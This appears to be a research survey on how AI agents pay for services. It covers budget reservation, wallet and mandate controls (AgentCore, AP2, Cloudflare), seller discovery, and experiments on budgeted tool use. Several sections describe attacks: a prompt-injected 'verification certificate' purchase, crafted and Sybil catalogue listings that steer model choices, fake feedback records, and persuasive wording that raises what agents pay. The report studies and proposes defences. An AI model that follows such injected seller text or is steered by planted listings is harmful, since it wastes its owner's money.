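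The method sometimes refuses a call that the budget could have covered. If it refuses call B because call A might use the money, and A then fails, the agent has to try B again. Retrying is usually a minor nuisance compared with going over the limit.

Deciding when to release reserved money is harder. If the signing fails, no valid payment exists and the service can release the money at once. If the signing succeeds and the connection then drops, the seller may still be able to collect. If the service released A's $0.08 after ten seconds and used it for B, the seller could still settle A's authorisation 30 seconds later, and the total would again be $1.06. The service therefore has to keep the money reserved until the payment settles or the authorisation expires.

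AWS promises in its documentation to restore the money when signing fails. But its success status means only that the payment was signed, so a signed payment that the seller never collects may well still count against the session's limit. The agent would then have slightly less to spend than it should, which is safer than having more.

For an "upto" payment, the service has to reserve the full ceiling, and it can release the unused part only once it learns the final charge.

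### Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare

AgentCore's session budget is in addition to the wallet's own controls. The owner authorises the agent through Spend Permissions in a Coinbase wallet, or Delegated Actions in a Privy wallet. AWS says the owner can revoke either permission on the wallet provider's site. An owner who distrusts the developer's session settings can therefore revoke the agent's access without asking the developer or AWS.

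Stripe also limits larger and longer commitments. Doolpa's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026) reports that Stripe Projects, which lets agents open accounts and start subscriptions, sets a default cap of $100 a month for each provider. This doesn't limit total spending, because an agent that signs up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month.

Cloudflare announced its own wallets on 4 August 2026, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Each owner would have a main account and create a separate "virtual wallet" for each agent. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* lists three controls for these wallets: an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. An agent that reaches its limit would be able to ask an authorised person for more. But according to documentation dated 19 August (Cloudflare, 2026), customers could so far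 only reserve a name, not send, receive or hold money.

| Service | Limits | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore payments | session total and expiry | generally available |
| Coinbase Spend Permissions | owner's revocable permission to spend | works with AgentCore |
| Stripe's Privy Delegated Actions | owner's revocable permission to spend | works with AgentCore |
| Stripe Projects | $100 a month per provider by default | available |
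| Cloudflare Wallets | allowance, approved sellers, maximum transaction size | name reservation only |

As described, Cloudflare's controls are more specific than an AgentCore session, which has no list of sellers or maximum transaction size of its own. However, *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, points out that Cloudflare had not explained how an allowance would handle several payments arriving together. If Cloudflare doesn't reserve money for pending payments, the two eight-cent calls could exceed its allowance in the same way.

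### Mandates and purchases made while the owner is away

A budget limits how much an agent spends but does not record what the owner wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records this in a mandate, a signed statement of what an owner has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its login standards, is now developing AP2 further.

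AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the authorisation into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the items and is checked by the seller. The payment mandate covers the payment and is checked by the payment processor, any card network involved and the company that supplies the payment credentials. Each mandate can be "open", with conditions that a future purchase must meet, or "closed", for one particular purchase at a known price.

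If the owner is present, the process resembles an ordinary checkout. The agent assembles the order, and the owner sees the exact items and price and signs the closed mandates.

Open mandates are for purchases made while the owner is absent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. For the analyst, an open mandate might allow one filing about the manufacturer, from either of two sellers, for no more than $0.03 and within the next hour. The purchase would then work as follows:

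1. The agent drafts the conditions and repeats back to the analyst what it thinks it should buy.
2. The analyst approves and signs the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model does. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
3. The agent finds a filing for $0.02, and the seller signs a description of the order.
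4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. A digest of the order's contents ties them to it.
5. The seller checks the order against the analyst's conditions for the items. The supplier of the payment credentials checks the conditions for the payment.
6. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even if the seller also uses a language model. According to a summary by Eco, a stablecoin company, the owner can specify permitted sellers and acceptable items as well as a total. If the agent presented an order for the $0.25 "verification certificate" from the earlier prompt-injection example, the seller should reject it because the item doesn't match the mandate, even though the price is within the analyst's budget. If a dishonest seller skipped its own check, the payment mandate's $0.03 limit should still block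 the charge.

An item can meet every condition the owner set and still be useless, because software can easily check that a filing is for the right company and year but not whether its data will improve the report. The agent also writes the first draft of the conditions, so an owner who signs them without reading may authorise far more than intended. A seller who is unsure what the owner wants can ask the owner to come back and confirm, but the owner then loses the convenience of being away.

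*AP2 fits single purchases better than a series of paid calls.* An agent may present an open mandate again only after receiving a rejection for the last attempt, which prevents one mandate from authorising several different orders. The analyst's agent made nine purchases, which would require nine open mandates or one combined order, but the agent often learns what to buy next only after reading the last result. The rule also relies partly on the agent's good behaviour, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A seller who receives only one order can't easily tell whether the agent used the same mandate elsewhere.

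Racioppi's system, also called Mandato, suits repeated calls better. Its mandate lists tools and marks each one "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". For example, the agent might buy filings under $0.05 automatically but need the analyst's confirmation for datasets, with a total limit of $0.50. Anything the mandate doesn't mention is forbidden. If the agent hires another agent, it can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones.

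Racioppi presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results, and leaves open how spending limits should work when one agent delegates to others. If an agent with a $0.50 limit gives three helpers $0.50 each, no helper's limit exceeds the original, but together they could spend $1.50. To stay within $0.50, the helpers would have to draw on one shared total, reserving money from it in the same way as before.

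### Is a cap enough?

The argument for relying on a cap is that it limits how much the owner can lose. Papper points out that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and that $10 is plenty for trying services that cost a few cents each. In this view, a cap gives the agent more freedom, because the analyst can let it try an unfamiliar seller when the worst outcome is losing $0.50. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) similarly argues that, in finance generally, the economic benefit comes from increasing the number of actions that people can safely delegate.

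Having a person approve each purchase can easily cost more than the loss it prevents. If an analyst earns $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each approval, each one costs $0.25. Approving all nine purchases would cost $2.25 to protect a budget of $0.50.

This argument is persuasive for one small task, but owners also need an overall limit. A company that runs 200 such tasks a day could lose $100 a day, or $3,000 in a 30-day month, without exceeding any session budget. A cap also limits only spending on purchases. If a false filing leads the analyst to recommend a bad investment, the loss could be many times the two cents the filing cost.

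Critics of caps object that a series of acceptable payments can add up to something the owner never wanted. InfoQ describes Cloudflare's planned controls as "a budget rather than a policy", since each compares the current payment with a fixed limit. It gives three examples of rules that such controls can't express:

- pay only sellers that the agent has already checked against an approved catalogue;
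- don't pay two sellers for the same thing within an hour;
- get approval before the first purchase from a new seller.

Zhang and colleagues list ways in which valid payments can go beyond what an owner intended, including repetition, splitting and timing. Suppose the analyst must approve anything over $0.25. The supplier dataset costs $0.30, but a seller could avoid the approval step by offering it as two halves at $0.15 each. A rule based on the total paid to each seller would catch this, unless the seller used two wallet addresses. Zhang and colleagues also note that owners usually grant permission in advance, and nothing checks the purpose again as the work changes. An agent might keep buying supplier data after the analyst's question has turned out to be about debt.

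Parts of this criticism go too far. AWS's Policy product uses a language for rules about agents, tools and parameters, contrary to InfoQ's statement that providers in this field offer limits and no policy languages. However, AWS describes the product as evaluating one request at a time, so the criticism about sequences still holds. Zhang and colleagues include programmable wallets that enforce cumulative limits in their survey, although they write that authorisation rules don't capture cumulative spending.

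Two of InfoQ's three rules would be fairly easy to enforce, because software can keep a list of sellers the agent has checked and a list of those it has paid. The rule against buying the same thing twice is harder to enforce. A program can spot two identical requests to one seller, but two sellers may offer the same filing under different names. Deciding whether the documents match takes judgement, and a language model may get it wrong.

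Some companies add a further check before payment. AWS's *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a Solv Labs system that adds governance checks to AgentCore payments, applying rules to each transaction. The whole process, including settlement, takes under four seconds. That delay hardly matters for a single filing, but a thousand consecutive calls could take more than an hour.

Rules of this kind still can't determine whether a purchase is a good idea. Racioppi says his own design constrains "authority, not judgment". Even with a perfect mandate, a hijacked agent could, at worst, use everything the mandate allows.

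A person who approves each purchase can supply some of that judgement. The analyst might reject the certificate at once, or know that a colleague already has the dataset. AWS lets developers turn off automatic payment so that a person can decide first. For a large or unusual purchase, human approval may be the best protection.

Asking a person to approve each small purchase removes most of the benefit of delegating it. The analyst wanted to work on something else, and each request brings back the mental effort that Szabo blamed for the failure of micropayments. People may also start to approve requests without reading them. Racioppi warns that oversight which operators bypass is "oversight in name only", and plans to measure how long people take to respond and how often they abandon a request. His warning about fatigue is reasonable, but there are no results yet.

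Owners can compromise by requiring approval only in exceptional cases. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that trade and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only gives advice. A "supervised" agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits and refers exceptions to a person. A "delegated" agent acts within a broader policy, and a person periodically reviews its work. At the highest level, people set only goals and general constraints.

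With a $0.25 threshold, the analyst's agent would be supervised in this sense. It would make its nine small purchases on its own and ask for approval once, for the $0.30 dataset. Adding the rule about new sellers might lead to two or three more requests on the first report, and fewer on later ones as the list of known sellers grows.

Financial firms have also tended to delegate only partially. Gong cites a 2024 report in which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 percent of the UK financial firms they surveyed were using AI. Of the uses these firms reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. The figures cover AI decisions of every kind and predate the payment services described here, so they don't show how much money the firms would trust an agent to spend.

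## Experiments on how agents find sellers and compare offers

A budget limits how much the analyst's agent can spend, but the agent still has to find sellers and choose between them. A seller that can influence this choice can get the agent's money without breaking any of the owner's rules.

### Where agents look for sellers

The simplest way for an agent to find sellers is to use a fixed list. A developer picks a few services, tests them and gives the agent a tool for each. An agent limited to one filings service and one market-data service will never deal with an unfamiliar seller, but it can't buy the supplier dataset if the developer didn't think of it. Someone also has to update the list when a service closes or raises its price.

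MCP registries are directories of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. An entry typically gives a server's name, a description and connection instructions. Usually a developer browses the registry and installs a server before the work starts. The entry doesn't establish that the server's tools produce good results.

An agent can search a catalogue of paid services for a seller in the middle of a task. Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, called Bazaar, has its own MCP server, so the agent can search it with a tool call. AWS's *Agents that transact* (May 2026) announced that agents could reach Bazaar through Amazon's gateway and pay for more than 10,000 endpoints, which are web addresses that each provide one particular service. A developer who wants a curated selection can use AWS's Policy product to permit only certain tools.

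Agents have fewer sellers to choose from than the number of endpoints suggests. In a snapshot from April 2026, Li and colleagues counted 13,760 endpoints on 420 domains, with one domain accounting for 77.5 percent of the endpoints. Some catalogue listings also don't work.

### From a query to a shortlist

A model can't read thousands of listings before each purchase, so search software narrows them down first. To study this step, Li and colleagues built a search that approximates Bazaar's, using listings from another public catalogue, x402scout. If the analyst's agent used it to find a filing, the search would go like this:

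1. The agent writes a query, such as "annual company filings".
2. The software compares the query with each listing's name, description and tags.
3. It ranks the listings by how well they match and uses a trust score to break ties.
4. It returns the top ten.
5. The model reads those ten, including their descriptions and prices, and picks one.

Sellers write most of the text that matters in steps 2 and 5, so a well-written description helps a listing get onto the shortlist and then helps persuade the model. Price does not affect the shortlist ranking, so the agent will never see a seller ranked eleventh, even if it is cheaper.

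### How a dishonest seller can win the selection

Li and colleagues used this search to test whether an attacker could steer agents towards its own paid service. They ran 15 queries in each of 12 categories, such as weather, security and document generation, with three models. In one test, the attacker added a single listing per category, with a name and description written to look relevant to a model. In another, a Sybil attack (where one party poses as several), it added one, three or five realistic listings under different domains.

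| Model | One crafted listing | One realistic listing | Three realistic listings | Five realistic listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.8% | 29.3% | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% | 27.1% | 46.5% | 58.2% |

The percentages are how often the model picked one of the attacker's listings. Each model made about 180 choices in each test, so the margin of error is roughly seven points, and the differences between models may be due to chance.

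The experiment doesn't include the same listing with plain wording, so it has no exact baseline for the crafted text. The nearest comparison is the single realistic listing, which the models picked 27.5 percent of the time overall. They picked the crafted listing about two and a half times as often.

With five listings the attacker's overall share rose to 60.2 percent, but part of that increase is simple arithmetic. If all five reach a shortlist of ten, a model choosing at random will pick one of them half the time. A single listing would win 10 percent of random choices, so the realistic listings beat chance in both cases, though by less when there were five. (In categories with few sellers, the shortlist may have had fewer than ten entries, and the attacker's random share would have been higher.)

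The attack worked less often where more sellers competed. In document generation, each of the three models picked one of the attacker's five listings 93.3 percent of the time. In the crowded cryptocurrency category, they did so 13.3 to 20 percent of the time.

The test ended once the model picked a listing, so it measured choices rather than financial losses. The attacker's service might even have worked. But adding listings costs almost nothing, and a spending cap can't detect this kind of steering.

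Li and colleagues recommend that catalogue operators check sellers' claims, reject listings that contain instructions aimed at a model, and make it harder for one party to register under many names. They also recommend rankings that prevent a single provider from filling the shortlist. They did not test these defences. An owner can avoid most of the problem by approving sellers in advance, but the agent will then miss new ones.

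### Identity and feedback records

A catalogue could rank sellers better if it had reliable information about their past work. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, is meant to provide this. Its identity records give each agent or service a permanent number and a link to a file describing what it offers, where to reach it and whether it accepts x402. Its feedback records contain a score and optional tags for what the score measures, such as "uptime". They can also link to a file with proof that the reviewer paid for something.

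*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
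| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallet funds traced back to the same source. Shared funding alone doesn't prove coordination, since a company might fund wallets for many separate users. But they also found groups of reviewers that moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and tags each time, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

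Even honest scores are hard to compare. Under the tag "review", some people on Ethereum scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be good or very bad. The standard's built-in summary averages scores with almost no limit on their size, so one extreme entry can move an agent's rating to any level. Leaving a review on Base cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

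Xiong and colleagues suggest fixed scales for each tag, a median instead of an average, and a limit on how much one reviewer or funding source can influence a score. They also recommend that every review refer to a real payment or task. This would help less for very cheap services, because a seller could use a second wallet to buy its own one-cent search, get the cent back and then review itself. For now, the analyst's agent would learn little from an ERC-8004 score about which of two filing sellers to trust.

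### When more search results lead to worse choices

Much of the experimental evidence on how agents compare offers comes from simulated shopping. Shopping differs from a search for filings, but in both tasks the model reads several sellers' descriptions and prices and chooses one.

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and the researchers scored a purchase as

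benefit = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $10, its value is $20, and a customer who pays $9 at a suitable restaurant gains $11. One who pays $7 at a restaurant without the required seating loses $7.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary text search, the total benefit was lower, and longer lists of results lowered it further. Going from 3 results to 100 in the restaurant market reduced it by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be able to do better than its figure suggests.

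Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses give the model more text to work through and bring in poor offers early. These are 2025 models, so the size of the drop is now mainly of historical interest. A developer can still take the simple precaution of filtering listings with ordinary code before the model reads them.

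### The effect of order

All the models in the Microsoft experiment tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as making a better offer. An agent that requests quotes from several sellers at once might have the same weakness. Its software could wait for all the quotes, or for a set time, before passing any to the model.

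An offer's position in a list also affects whether an agent chooses it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests in which agents chose among eight randomly placed products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. The bias persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, which is closer to what an agent receives from a catalogue. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

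Newer tests suggest that the problem has shrunk for agents that reason more before choosing. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions, run with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank hurt a listing less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Order affected the final choice mostly at low reasoning effort. But extra reasoning costs money, so a developer who wants to keep a one-cent purchase cheap has good reason to choose a low setting.

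Shuffling the shortlist is an easier defence. It prevents any seller from consistently benefiting from a model's preference for first place, though the preference itself remains.

### The effect of wording

In the same mock shop, the researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description, telling it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while a few had very large ones, including a gain of 23.6 points for a phone cover.

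Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an agent would pay for a product because of a sentence in its description. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one description and raised that product's price in steps. The "price-equivalent" of the sentence is the smallest premium at which the model picks the product no more than half the time. They alternated which product came first and which one had the sentence, so that neither order nor the product itself could explain the result.

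These are some of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

| Added text | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| a neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| a best-seller claim citing over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival listing: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the neutral sentence and the best-seller claim appear to have the same effect. As the price rises, the model soon stops choosing the product with the neutral sentence, but it will pay about $17 extra on a $130 pair of headphones with the best-seller claim. The last row is stranger because both listings give the same return rate and differ only in phrasing.

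Relevance mattered too. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones but only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine.

The study is recent, but many of the models it tested are old, and results varied widely between models. For the best-seller claim, the price-equivalent was 13.4 percent with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.8 percent with Claude Sonnet. Buecheler and colleagues warn that these figures combine the claim's effect with the model's sensitivity to price. A model whose choices barely respond to price will therefore appear easy to persuade.

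Paying more for a popular product can be sensible if the claim of popularity is true, and the researchers gave the models no reason to doubt it. In an open catalogue, an agent often cannot check such claims. If the 12.9 percent premium carried over to a two-cent filing, it would add about a quarter of a cent, or $2.58 over a thousand filings. The larger risk is that a persuasive description leads the agent to buy a filing that is wrong.

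### The effect of price

When products differ only in price, most models prefer the cheaper one, but some do so unreliably. Buecheler and colleagues also offered models two matched products with no added sentence, one of them 10 percent more expensive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet picked the more expensive one about 1 percent of the time, Claude Haiku 18 percent, GPT-4o mini 35 percent and Amazon's Nova Micro 44 percent, which is close to choosing at random. An owner who picks a small model to save on computing costs could lose some of the savings by overpaying for products.

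Ratings can outweigh price in agents' choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments that altered prices, ratings and promotional text on shopping pages. According to the MIT Media Lab, the experiments covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. o4-mini had an 81-point bias towards the better-rated product. When ratings were equal, models favoured the cheaper product, with a 93-point bias for Llama 4 Maverick. The models seemed to apply one criterion at a time instead of weighing the two together.

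In the mock shop, the trade-off was more gradual. The estimates in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* imply that if an agent chose a product 10 percent of the time, a 10 percent price rise would reduce that share to about 8.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rating 0.1 higher would raise the share to 15.4 and 16.0 percent, respectively. An agent that gives ratings this much weight is vulnerable to manipulation if the ratings are as easy to fake as those under ERC-8004.

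Owners can influence how agents weigh price against badges and position. Telling the agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it and reduced the effect of the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, though some position bias remained.

A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As in the earlier work, the models generally prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, and a product's position affects each model differently. Because preferences vary between model versions, an owner who has tested an agent's choices needs to test them again after an update.

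### Why the lowest price may not be the best offer

The Microsoft experiment compared the models with a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right menu. Even with an ordinary text search, the commercial models did better than this rule, because the rule ignored amenities and often picked a restaurant that didn't meet the customer's needs. The analyst's agent faces the same problem when two sellers appear to offer the same filing for $0.02 and $0.03. The cheaper one might be out of date, fail to arrive or take a minute to load.

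A sound comparison puts these factors in the same unit. For a seller that charges even when a call fails, the expected benefit of one purchase is

(1 − failure rate) × quality − price − cost of delay,

where quality means what a delivered filing is worth to the analyst on average, allowing for errors. Suppose the two sellers have these hypothetical figures:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
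| Price | $0.02 | $0.03 |
| Failure rate | 20% | 2% |
| Average worth of a delivered filing | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| Cost of delay | $0.005 | $0.001 |
| Expected benefit | $0.047 | $0.067 |

Seller B costs 50 percent more but is the better choice by two cents. If a failed call costs nothing, as when an x402 seller settles the payment only after doing the work, Seller A's benefit rises to $0.051, still less than Seller B's. An agent that retries failed calls also has to include the expected cost of the retries.

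Comparing offers also costs money, because the model has to search, read the listings and reason about them. If that costs $0.03, it is more than the two-cent gain on a single filing. If the agent reuses the result, the comparison pays for itself by the second filing. Costs on this scale are realistic, given the models' computing costs in the tests by Chen and colleagues. When an agent only occasionally buys a one-cent search, it may be best to take any acceptable seller from an approved list.

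Reliable failure rates are harder to get than prices. The shopping experiments gave agents prices, ratings and descriptions, but not a record of how often each seller failed to deliver. Listings are unlikely to include that record, and public feedback is too easy to fake, so the best source is the owner's purchase records, which take time to build up. After ten successful purchases in a row, a seller's true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After a hundred, the upper limit is about 3 percent. A company that combines the records of all its agents will reach a hundred purchases much sooner than an analyst who buys three filings per report.

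## Experiments on keeping to a budget

A hard limit will stop the analyst's agent at $0.50, but it can't make the agent buy the right things before the money runs out. Researchers have tested how well agents plan their spending under a limit, and whether extra software helps. Most of these experiments used invented prices, or limited searches or tokens instead of money. (Tokens here are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and that model providers charge for. They are unrelated to digital currencies.)

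### The problem in formal terms

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, define a budgeted task by a user's question, a budget B and a list of tools, each with a price per call. The agent calls tools one at a time, reads what each returns, and decides when to stop and answer. Its reward is

- the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, if the total cost is at most B;
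- zero, if the total cost is more than B.

An excellent report that cost $0.51 would therefore score the same as no report. With a hard limit, the agent would instead run out of money, perhaps with half the information it needs.

Ranking the tools by value for money and buying from the top of the list is rarely enough, because the value of information usually depends on what else the agent buys. A one-cent search can be worth a lot because it shows which filing to buy, and a filing may be worth little without the market data to go with it.

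One test task gave an agent 50 credits to collect Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent had the price of every tool. It first used a cash-flow tool for 38 credits, which returned part of what the user wanted. That left 12 credits, but the agent then bought the balance sheet for 23 and finished with 61 spent. Stopping at 38 would have kept it within budget, but the task would still have failed because the first purchase left too little for the rest.

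### How INTENT checks a purchase

Liu, Tian and colleagues built a program called INTENT that checks each tool call before it goes ahead:

1. INTENT simulates the rest of the task. A small language model makes up a plausible, successful result for the proposed call, the agent responds as if it were real, and this continues until the agent gives an answer. The simulated calls are the agent's plan if everything goes well.
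2. Another small model estimates the chance that each call will give the agent what it wants.
3. INTENT divides each call's price by that chance.
4. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by a risk factor, γ.
5. It allows the call if both the price and the risk-adjusted total fit within the remaining budget.

If INTENT refuses, it shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and chances of success, and the agent revises its plan.

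The division in step 3 accounts for retries. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, an agent that keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost = price ÷ p.

A $0.05 tool that succeeds a quarter of the time costs $0.05 ÷ 0.25 = $0.20 on average per success. A $0.15 tool that succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about $0.17, so it is cheaper per success even though each call costs three times as much.

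With a fixed budget, the agent also has to consider how many attempts it can afford. The chance of getting at least one success depends on the money left:

| Money left | $0.05 tool | $0.15 tool |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2 attempts, 44% | unaffordable |
| $0.15 | 3 attempts, 58% | 1 attempt, 90% |
| $0.30 | 6 attempts, 82% | 2 attempts, 99% |

With $0.15 left and γ set to 1, INTENT would reject both tools, because their expected costs of $0.20 and $0.17 exceed what is left. That would be too cautious, because one of them has a 90 percent chance of working. The researchers set γ to 0.5, which allows plans with an expected cost of up to twice the remaining money. This doesn't risk overspending, because INTENT still checks that each call is affordable.

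In the Google task, INTENT estimated that the 38-credit tool had a 35 percent chance of success, which made its expected cost about 109 credits. Adding about 11 for the income statement brought the total to 120, or 60 after the risk adjustment (0.5 × 120), so INTENT rejected the purchase. The agent then proposed a 7-credit cash-flow tool, which INTENT also rejected because it estimated a 2 percent chance of success. INTENT approved a third tool, which cost 9 credits. The agent then bought the income statement for 11 and the balance sheet for 23, bringing its total spending to 43 credits.

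The formula assumes that failed calls cost the full price, but an x402 seller that settles after doing the work may charge nothing when its server fails. It will still charge for a search that finds nothing useful. The formula also assumes that each attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. An agent may learn from a failed search and write a better query, but retrying won't help if the database doesn't have the filing. INTENT also allows a call it has just refused if the agent immediately proposes it again and can afford it.

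### What the tests found

The researchers used 765 tasks from an existing benchmark, StableToolBench. Each task had a budget of 50 credits and about 20 relevant tools, randomly priced between 5 and 50 credits. Since the average price was 27.5, the budget covered fewer than two calls to a typical tool.

With no price information, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 65.5 percent of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 75.3 percent. When the prompt included the prices and a running total, they still overspent on 32.8 and 12.4 percent. The other methods in the table enforced the budget, so the agents never exceeded it:

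| Method | Solved within budget, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved within budget, GPT-5 nano | Tokens used, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 18.1% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Prices and running total in prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| Plain blocking | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.14 / 1.08 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% | 4.13 / 5.76 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.70 / 2.40 |

With plain blocking, software stops any approach that leads to a call the agent can't afford, and the agent tries another. This solved 14 more tasks per hundred than the prompt did with GPT-4.1 mini, and about 9 more with GPT-5 nano, although some of the gain may come from the repeated attempts. INTENT solved another 19 per hundred with each model. It also spent less, averaging 24.9 credits per task with GPT-4.1 mini versus 35.2 for plain blocking.

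Simpler versions of INTENT keep much of its advantage. When the researchers replaced its estimate for each call with the tool's average success rate in past records, GPT-4.1 mini solved 62.7 percent of tasks, a drop that could be due to chance. Without simulating later steps, it solved 60.2 percent. An owner who keeps good purchase records might therefore get much of the benefit from a table of each seller's success rate.

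These results come from small, older models, and all 12 newer models that Chen and colleagues tested completed a simple budgeted task with real payments. A bigger problem is that the invented prices were random, so an expensive tool was no better on average than a cheap one, and the agent lost no quality by avoiding it. A real premium dataset may cost more because it is better. Random prices do stop a model from relying on memorised prices, which is why *CostBench* (2025), an earlier test of whether agents can find the cheapest plan, also draws new prices for each task.

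When services are cheap, INTENT's extra computation could also cost more than it saves. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, even GPT-6 Luna's computation cost more than the data it bought. If planning doubled that cost, the increase would be more than the agent's total spending on data.

### BATS and the running count

Liu, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, introduced BATS in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). Their budgets were quotas, such as 100 searches and 100 page visits, and their agents often used too little of them. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only about 14 searches with a quota of 100. It stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

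Their simplest remedy was a Budget Tracker, which adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With the tracker and a quota of 10 calls, the model answered 12.8 percent of questions correctly, about the same as the 12.6 percent it managed with a quota of 100 and no tracker. Total cost, including computation, fell from 9.9 to 6.8 cents per question.

BATS adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent separates the clues in a question that can suggest candidate answers from those that can only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it has an answer, it tests it against each clue, then accepts it, investigates further or switches to another approach, depending partly on how many calls remain. With quotas of 100 calls, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6 to 24.6 percent.

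BATS did less well in the INTENT experiment. With GPT-5 nano, it solved fewer tasks than plain blocking and used more than five times as many tokens. But Liu, Tian and colleagues had to adapt it from separate quotas to a single budget, and they limited its self-checks to keep costs down. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about small priced tasks than about the long searches BATS was built for.

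### Whether telling the agent its budget helps

Putting the budget in the prompt is the simplest of these methods, but the evidence for it is mixed. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that most models made fewer tool calls as the price per call rose but systematically exceeded the budget.

A controlled experiment by Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, found no benefit at all. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each, and the software stopped it after roughly two attempts' worth of tokens. Some runs included a sentence stating the budget, some an unrelated sentence of similar length, and some neither:

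| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No tight limit | 73.5% |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Limit, with unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, with budget sentence | 57.9% |

The model apparently gained nothing from the information about the budget. Results were 4.4 points better with the budget notice than with no sentence, but 7.2 points better with the unrelated sentence. Reminders at every turn made no difference. The limit itself had a large effect, cutting the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also lowered success by 20 points.

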